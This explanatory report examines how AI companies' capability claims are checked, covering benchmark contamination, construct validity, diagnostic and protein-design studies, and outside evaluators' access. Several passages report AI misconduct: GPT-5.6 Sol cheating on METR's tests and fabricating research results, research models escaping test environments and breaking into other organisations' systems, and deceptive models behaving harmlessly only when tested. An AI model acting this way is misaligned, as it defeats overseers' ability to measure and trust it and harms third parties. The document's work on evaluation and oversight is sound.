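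Measuring how many points contamination adds is much harder. OpenAI didn't publish the number of problems each model had memorized. The nearest thing to a recent measurement is its finding that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its staff had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a feature that the tests required but the task description didn't, and placed it in roughly the right software release.

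Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points out of 100. The true effect could be smaller, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the unstated details, or larger, because exposure may also have helped it with ordinary tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites an older, larger estimate from Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), who found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the coding questions most similar to a model's training data and those least similar. But questions that resemble a lot of public code may also be easier, so contamination may not explain the whole gap.

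A model can rely on memorized knowledge without the benchmark being contaminated. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent with and without web access. Astra solved 49 problems with it and 46 without, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times, even though many problems depend on formulas from specialized papers. The researchers concluded that the models had memorized much of the physics literature. A well-read physicist does the same, and as far as the researchers know, the answers weren't public. They concede that some answers may have leaked, because some of the physicists involved had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

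Companies sometimes disclose signs that a model has memorized benchmark questions. Ganhotra cites two launch posts. In the one for GPT-5.5, OpenAI attached a note about evidence of memorization to the SWE-Bench Pro score. In the one for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that its screening had flagged some of the problems in three coding benchmarks. Ganhotra objects that the companies keep publishing the scores. These warnings help, but readers also need to know how many questions the company flagged, what the model scored on the rest, and when the training data ends. An outsider can then test the model on fresh or altered questions through an ordinary account, without access to the training data.

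### Cheating by the model

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks they can complete. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same type of harness. By cheating, METR (2026) means that a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

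| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR can measure reliably |

METR doesn't regard any of the three results as a robust measurement. A simpler case shows why no rule for scoring cheating is clearly right. Suppose Heron 2 attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50/70, or 71%, if the developer drops those tasks. The first rule may understate what Heron 2 can do, since it might have solved some of the 30 honestly if it had tried. The second gives it credit for skills it never showed. Dropping the tasks changes the test, and when METR tried it, several of the most informative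 long tasks had no data left.

Anyone who repeated METR's test with the same rule for scoring cheating attempts might well get 11.3 hours again and still not know what Sol can do. A developer should publish its rule, the number of attempts it flagged and the score under each alternative rule. It should also describe how it looked for cheating, because the number it finds is only a minimum. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the report should include that wording too.

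OpenAI has been fairly open about Sol's behavior. It acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results in Sol's system card, as R&D World reported, and it gave METR access to Sol's unedited reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these problems. It also concluded, partly from other scores that OpenAI supplied, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

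On some benchmarks, cheating seems to be rare. LayerLens' *The Score on the Box*, a blog post from a company that sells evaluation services, cites figures from the American standards agency NIST in which models gamed the grader at a rate of 4.8% on a computer-security benchmark and 0.2% on SWE-bench. An outside tester can also make cheating harder, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench Verified by blocking network access and removing material that contains the human solutions. If a score falls sharply under such controls, someone should read the records of the original runs.

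### A weak link to the ability

A benchmark can have correct answers, new questions and no cheating during the test, and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark designers ensure that their tests measure what they are meant to. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing. To compare models, 16.0% used error margins or statistical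 tests. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The choice of questions can limit what a score means even when every question is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a math competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A test can also measure more than one skill. GSM8K, a set of school math problems, requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so weakness in any of the three may cause a model to fail.

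The review makes eight recommendations, which would apply to LedgerFix like this:

| Recommendation | What LedgerFix's makers could do |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | State which kinds of repair the test covers and which it leaves out |
| Measure only that ability | Check that models don't fail just because of the answer format |
| Choose representative tasks | Sample programs from many firms, not only the easiest to collect |
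| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | List any programs from older benchmarks |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some programs private |
| Compare models statistically | Publish error margins |
| Analyze the errors | Sort Heron 2's 116 failures by cause |
| Justify the link to the ability | Explain why success here should predict success on a firm's own software |

These counts describe academic benchmarks up to 2024. The review left out tests that companies released without peer review, so it can't show whether those are better or worse. Its coding also involved a lot of judgment, and two reviewers who separately read 46 of the papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52).

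Outsiders can partly test construct validity using only published scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard checks. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Their scores should also be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If LedgerFix scores correlated as strongly with general coding scores as with scores on other accounting tests, LedgerFix would probably be measuring general coding skill. Discriminant validity is hard to check in practice because newer models tend to be better at almost everything, which makes most benchmarks look related.

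A developer can also limit its claim to what its test measured. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents match world experts at well-defined calculations. They add that this doesn't make the agents equally good at physics research, where someone first has to choose a worthwhile question and turn it into a calculation. Developers could add a similar caveat to most of the results in a launch table.

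### Can a flawed benchmark still rank models correctly?

A flawed benchmark can still show a customer which of two models is better, because faults that affect both equally won't change their order. For example, FrontierMath's rankings stayed broadly similar after errors were corrected in 42% of its problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts.

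Wrong answer keys can make the gap between models look smaller, even when the ranking is correct. A model loses a point to a wrong key only if it would have found the right answer, so strong models lose more points. If 42% of a test's answer keys are wrong, spread evenly over easy and hard questions, a model that can solve 90% of the problems will score about 52%, and one that can solve 50% will score 29%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 23. When two models are already close, it becomes harder to tell whether the difference in their scores is due to luck.

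The reply also fails when a fault affects some models more than others. Contamination depends on what each company trained on, and cheating varies from model to model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that under METR's usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success would presumably put Sol far ahead of both, unless the same rule raised their estimates by as much. Rankings are also least reliable near the top of a faulty test, because once the leading models have solved nearly all the sound problems, the differences between their scores depend mostly on which models pass the broken ones.

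Some decisions depend on a model's actual score, not just on how it ranks against other models. OpenAI uses coding tests to help decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and a test that fails correct solutions could make the model look safer than it is. Flawed tests can also distort forecasts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how many problems the models of the time could solve at all. It assumed that 10% of the problems contained errors, a figure meant to be cautious, but the true share was about four times as high. Some problems that seemed out of reach may have had the wrong answer in the key.

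### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine. Anyone who publishes a ranking would have to report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what they did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would also publish a score for that part. The norm has no rule for cheating, and METR's experience with Sol is a good reason to add one.

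For Heron 2, the trail could be quite short:

"Engineers reviewed all 400 programs and found 20 with faulty tests, listed in the appendix. Heron 2 repaired 284 of the 400 programs (71%) and 281 of the 380 with sound tests (74%). It could recite parts of the solution for 12 of those 380. Excluding those 12, it repaired 270 of 368 (73%). We found four attempts at cheating and counted them as failures."

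The three scores are close, so faulty tests and recalled answers made little difference here. If the last score had been 55%, the same few lines would have changed how readers interpret the result. Most of the work is in the review, which only one party has to do for each version of a benchmark. OpenAI has already reviewed much of two benchmarks but, as Ganhotra notes, it published its overall findings without the labels for each task. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate any model's score on the sound tasks.

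Publishing the full list of hidden requirements carries a risk, because the list would show how to pass the tests and could end up in future models' training data. Benchmark makers could avoid this by correcting the task descriptions, or by giving the list to an independent tester and publishing only the totals.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. In its launch post for GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI reported that the model scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for its predecessor. It gave no scores for rivals and didn't explain how anyone had vetted the tasks. Keeping the questions secret helps to prevent contamination, but a company could publish the number of tasks, the share that reviewers rejected and the rule for cheating without revealing any questions.

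## How are claims of scientific results and real-world benefit checked?

AI companies also announce results that don't come from benchmarks, such as a solved math problem, a working protein or a more accurate medical diagnosis. Some are easier to check than a benchmark score. For example, anyone with the right software can check a computer-readable proof, even without access to the model that wrote it. Checking other claims requires a laboratory experiment or a trial with people.

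### Ten problems that someone had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind a large collection of difficult problems, many still unsolved, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, tracks on a website. In October 2025, Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

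Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. The Decoder explained that "open" on the website only meant that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI researchers acknowledged that the model had found existing papers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

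Sellke accurately described the problems as "listed as open", but Weil was wrong to call them "previously unsolved". Finding a forgotten solution is useful because it can save a mathematician months of work on a problem already solved, but it is a different achievement from finding a new proof. Checking the proofs wouldn't have exposed Weil's mistake, because the old proofs could all be correct. OpenAI needed to search the literature or ask Bloom before the announcement.

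OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when it announced that it had disproved a belief mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years about another problem. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that the company published supporting remarks from several mathematicians, including Bloom. Bloom had publicly corrected OpenAI before, so this support is fairly strong evidence, even though OpenAI arranged for the remarks to appear with its announcement.

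### What a proof checker can settle

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. According to Quanta Magazine, about 10,000 AI agents found a blowup using an unreleased OpenAI model, under the direction of the company's mathematicians.

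OpenAI had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof must include every step, and a program tests whether each one follows from the rules of logic and earlier results, rejecting the proof if any step fails. Scientific American wrote that this check "all but guarantees" correctness. Readers can accept the proof without trusting OpenAI or understanding how its model works.

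Someone still has to read the statement at the top of the Lean file and confirm that it matches the announcement. OpenAI proved the versions of the problem that allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Its fluid starts at rest and would never move without that force. The official problem accepts such an answer, but the proof does not show blowup in an undisturbed fluid, and checking it in Lean could not reveal that a reader had misunderstood this.

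Outsiders also need the proof file to check a result. OpenAI described its Navier-Stokes result to journalists before publishing the proof, so at first nobody else could check it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released Lean files alongside their own proofs about related fluid equations, The Next Web reported. OpenAI then published a paper and its Lean code. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

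Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method to work on a related one. OpenAI denies the allegations.

Lean can check that the proof is correct, but it can't settle the dispute over who had the idea first or show how much the mathematicians guided the agents. OpenAI disclosed that the agents took about 88 hours and that the work cost millions of dollars. If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. A university department could not assume that an ordinary subscription would let it do the same.

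A correct proof does not show how often the method fails. Suppose a company's agents try twenty famous problems and solve one. The theorem is still true, but a customer should expect far less from the model than if the agents had tried only that problem. To support a claim about the model's ability, the company should publish the list of problems it tried.

### An AI system against physicians

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is software that makes AI models work like a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, challenge one another and agree on an answer. Microsoft tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis, and it weighed the likely value of each test against its cost.

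In June 2025, King and Nori reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. The comparison group was 21 American and British doctors (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*), who averaged 20% (Space Daily, *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%*, 2026). The doctors were a weak comparator because they worked without reference materials, which a doctor with a puzzling patient would normally consult.

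The version of the study that appeared in *Science* in October 2026 added a fairer comparison. Park (2026), in the Korean article *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), gives these results:

| Cases and conditions | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| Journal cases, physicians with textbooks and web search | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
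| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

References raised the physicians' accuracy by 14 points and cut the system's advantage from nearly four times to just over two. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) used the fairer figure, calling the system "more than twice as accurate". The subheading of Park's article used Microsoft's figure of 3.7 and also applied it to emergencies, where the true ratio is 1.7.

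The emergency cases also help to answer a criticism from 2025, when The Stack asked whether the system was good only at "zebras", medical slang for rare diseases. The system's advantage was smaller on the more typical cases, but still large.

Park reports that TechCrunch objected that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, while a hospital would send such difficult cases to specialists or a team. Generalists are still a reasonable comparison for a system that has to cover every branch of medicine, and for patients who can't easily see a specialist. But Microsoft presents MAI-DxO as a tool to help doctors, so the most useful test would compare doctors who have the system with similar doctors who don't.

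Beating physicians also doesn't show that the panel software produced the lead. Testing that requires an ablation in which the same AI model works through the same cases with the same computing budget, but without the panel. If the model alone got 75% right, the software would account for 8 points of the 47-point lead over physicians with references, and the model for the other 39. If the model alone got 50%, the software would account for 33 points. A hospital that already pays for the model would want to know how much the software adds.

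Microsoft reports that MAI-DxO cut the estimated cost of diagnosis to between a third and a half of what it is with existing systems, so the panel software could be worth having even if it adds little accuracy.

The study of Microsoft's diagnostic system was a simulation and did not establish whether using the system would improve patients' health, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) pointed out. A correct diagnosis may not help a patient if it comes too late, or if the other likely diseases would be treated the same way. Microsoft has begun a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will involve real patients. It also plans to give researchers its evaluation code and cost-estimation method so they can examine the simulation in the meantime.

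### How many of the proteins worked?

A computer can predict that a protein will attach to its target, but a laboratory has to make the protein and test it to find out. In November 2026, OpenAI announced the results of such tests in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. The post's summary states that "Lab tests found evidence of binding across five targets." This statement is accurate, but it does not include the number of designs that worked.

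The main experiment concerned minibinders, very small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 designs based on GPT-6.2's work, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, gives the number for each target:

| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
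| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

More than half of the successes came from one target, so 10.9% is a poor guide to what a scientist with a different target should expect.

GPT-6.2 also had help from specialized models. It designed the proteins' shapes, but SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, the building blocks that determine how a protein folds. Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 then screened the candidates before Onava made any of them. The 322 designs had passed this screening, and the success rate would probably have been lower without it. To judge GPT-6.2, readers need to know how many designs it produced before the screening.

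The headline claim should include both the help from specialized models and the 11% success rate, because both change what the result means. It could say, "GPT-6.2 designed protein shapes. After specialized models chose the amino acids and screened the candidates, 35 of 322 designs bound their targets." OpenAI did disclose the help, and an 11% success rate can be valuable because a laboratory can test hundreds of candidates and continue with the few that work.

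It is less clear what OpenAI's result should be compared with. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compared the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program. Because the figures come from separate studies, differences in targets, screening or laboratory methods could explain much of the gap. In a controlled comparison, OpenAI would give RFdiffusion the same five targets and run its shapes through the same specialized models and laboratory tests. That would also show how much those models can achieve when another program supplies the shapes.

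Other experiments had much higher success rates. When OpenAI's researchers gave the model a known structure and asked for a new sequence, 85% of the designs for one target bound, as did 62% for another. In two tests with redesigned parts of antibodies, 128 of 182 designs and 179 of 272 bound. These tasks are probably easier because the model starts with an existing structure or antibody.

The best computer score and the laboratory results came from different models, so together they don't show what any single model can do. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required piece, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. The minibinders tested in the laboratory came from GPT-6.2, which scored slightly below RFdiffusion on MotifBench.

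Binding is only the first step toward a medicine. Faisal notes that the paper gives no measurements of the proteins' binding strength, potency or toxicity. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says it will next test whether the proteins do anything useful once bound.

### Do people know how much time AI saves them?

A trial by METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, is a good reason not to rely on users' answers when a company asks them whether AI makes them more productive.

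From February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers submitted tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, so difficult tasks were about equally likely to fall into either group. METR (2026) reported that the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet Bowley (2026) observed in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. They had expected it to save 24% of their time. For a task that takes 10 hours without AI, they expected to finish in 7.6 hours, but the measured average corresponds to 11.9.

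METR worried that people would take the slowdown as evidence that AI tools were generally useless. METR (2025) describes its efforts to report the result accurately at every length, from one sentence to a full paper. The figure was still being reported after the tools in the study had been superseded. In July 2026, the Chinese portal Sina ran the slowdown as a headline, *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), and also gave the 24% expectation.

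By then METR had newer results, from an experiment that began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Bowley warns against posts that present the −18% as proof of a productivity boost. Both later intervals include zero, and METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers had come to depend on AI so much that they didn't want to risk having to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

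A hypothetical example shows how this hides a benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't change the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up from the study, the remaining seven take 60 hours with AI and 70 without. The measured saving falls to 14%, even if METR assigns those seven at random.

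METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. The slowdown it found in 2025 therefore doesn't describe current tools. Its finding that experienced people can misjudge even whether AI is saving them time is still useful.

One solution is to give everyone the same task, so that nobody can hold back tasks that suit AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, so it worked about 1.8 times as fast. But the pilot used only one task and compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than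 without it.

### A claim that others can check

Suppose the developer of Heron 2 announces that accounting firms work 18% faster with its model. A version that readers could check might look like this:

"We randomly assigned 40 firms to use either Heron 2 or the software they already had, which included older AI tools. Firms with Heron 2 took an average of 4.1 days to close their monthly accounts, compared with 5.0 for the others. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.2 to 1.6 days. Our engineers spent about 30 hours at each firm setting up Heron 2. Our first trial, with 12 firms, found no clear difference. A university research group has the data from both trials and can publish its own analysis."

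The comparison is fair because those firms would otherwise have kept their existing software, just as doctors would otherwise have used their textbooks. The gain might have looked much larger if the developer had barred the other firms from using any AI.

The 30 hours of help matter to a firm that would have to do the setup itself. The developer could test how much of the gain depends on this help by having some firms install Heron 2 on their own. Mentioning the first trial lets readers see that the developer didn't simply repeat the experiment until it got a good result.

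Firms' accounts are confidential, so the developer can't publish all the data. Giving the research group access to the data and the right to publish its conclusions at least lets someone else find a mistake.

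## Who can check what the public cannot rerun, and what must companies allow?

Outsiders can check claims about unreleased models, private training data or internal tests only if the company gives them access, and the company usually sets the terms. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

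Someone with an ordinary account can test only the released model, with its safeguards on. Stanford HAI reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and notes that many of the companies block certain requests and that a company can restrict a tester's account. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, warned in 2024 that researchers who get around a company's terms of service risk legal claims. Some people who wrote to the agency proposed a "safe harbor" that would protect research into AI risks.

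### What each level of access can confirm

For Heron 2, the invented accounting model, the levels of access would work roughly like this:

| What the outsider gets | A claim it can check | What it still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Heron 2 scores about 71% on LedgerFix | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| Early access, including a version without safeguards | Heron 2 can't plan a bank fraud even with its safeguards off | Whether the model held back because it recognized the test |
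| Unedited reasoning, or the weights | Heron 2's reasoning shows no sign of cheating on LedgerFix | What the developer trained it on |
| Staff and records | The memory layer added 0.8 points in small models, and LedgerFix was not in the training data | Anything the developer didn't record |

An outsider would need access to a company's staff and records to check most of what earlier sections found missing, such as unpublished ablations, discarded model versions and benchmarks that the company ran but did not report.

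Access to a model's reasoning or weights matters more as models get better at recognizing tests. Apollo Research (2026) explains that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless during an evaluation and behave differently afterward. Examining the model's internal workings may reveal deception that doesn't show in its answers.

Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the summer's attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

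Outsiders often get less than they need. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) lists limited access, limited information and little time as common problems. For example, METR (2026) had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR ran a few tests of its own, but its assessment of the model's ability to do AI research relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR would have had little chance to notice if those scores were wrong.

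### Who does this work?

METR, probably the best-known of these evaluators, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. Apollo Research specializes in studying "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developer. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies model behavior such as deception and manipulation.

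Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. CAISI has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. It tries to get around safeguards, among other tests, and has said that its earlier tests uncovered vulnerabilities that Anthropic and OpenAI then fixed, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*. An article in Tech Policy Press accepts that these tests may be rigorous but argues that they are not independent of industry influence, and that CAISI's focus on national security leaves out concerns such as privacy.

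Commercial firms also do some of the testing. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the security company Pattern Labs among the testers of its o3 model, alongside METR, Apollo Research and the two government institutes. No single tester can cover everything, because a government body may be able to handle classified information and a specialist firm may know more about one kind of attack.

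### A review of Anthropic's February risk report

A review that METR completed in April 2026 shows in unusual detail what an outsider can do with private documents. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating scientific research. It argued that the model could not yet do the job of one of its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

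METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took from March 6 to April 27. METR's small team saw the survey questions, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for a speedup in AI research, and an internal review of the report. From an earlier project, it already had five passages omitted from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. The team could ask Anthropic's staff further questions in a shared chat channel.

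The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

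Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found this inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered the question. After the follow-up, 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered.

Contacting only the people with worrying answers can also bias a survey, because nobody finds out if someone else gave a reassuring answer after misreading the question. METR treated this as a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also objected to a survey heading about abilities "we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people toward a low estimate. It doubted that employees can accurately judge how much AI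 helps them, given the results of its own trial with programmers.

METR's last major objection was that the argument doesn't rule out the risk even if a model can't replace researchers completely. The model might still run all the experiments while humans choose the direction, and that could speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A reader who looked only at the verdict would have missed that METR found the company's evidence inadequate.

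METR published a second version of the review to account for a correction it expected Anthropic to make to the survey summary. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either version, but it allowed both and removed nothing. Much of the underlying evidence, including the internal test suites and monitoring data, stayed private. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the report.

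### More access, more redactions

METR had much more access to Anthropic later in the year. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

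The main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, that would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate and other changes accounted for the rest.

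The public can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since describing what speeds up Anthropic's research could help its rivals speed up too. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

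The private access still revealed uncertainty that Anthropic left out of the public version of its August risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

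The difference matters because a doubling due to AI is the warning sign that Anthropic looks for. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's published findings that Anthropic has crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

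### How independent are the reviewers?

CDT (2025), a digital-rights group in Washington, ranks assessments by independence. It places a company's assessment of itself lowest and one by a credible and "reasonably disinterested" outsider higher. To judge how disinterested an evaluator is, a reader needs to know who pays, who can block publication, who chooses the questions and how long the work lasts.

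OpenAI's newest program answers several of these questions openly. In September 2026, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms, which compare with METR's work at Anthropic as follows:

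| Assessment | Payment | Company's control over publication | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: February risk report | Not stated | Anthropic could veto the review | 7 weeks |
| METR: Claude Mythos 5.1 | None | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version | 10 business days with the model |
| METR: speed of AI research at Anthropic | None, apart from free use of models | Anthropic could redact non-public information | 11 weeks |
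| Transluce: OpenAI's alignment tests | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | 6 weeks |

Transluce can ask to see more during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to agree and also approves the individual staff members. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and it will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on findings the public never sees, but the committee is part of the organization under review.

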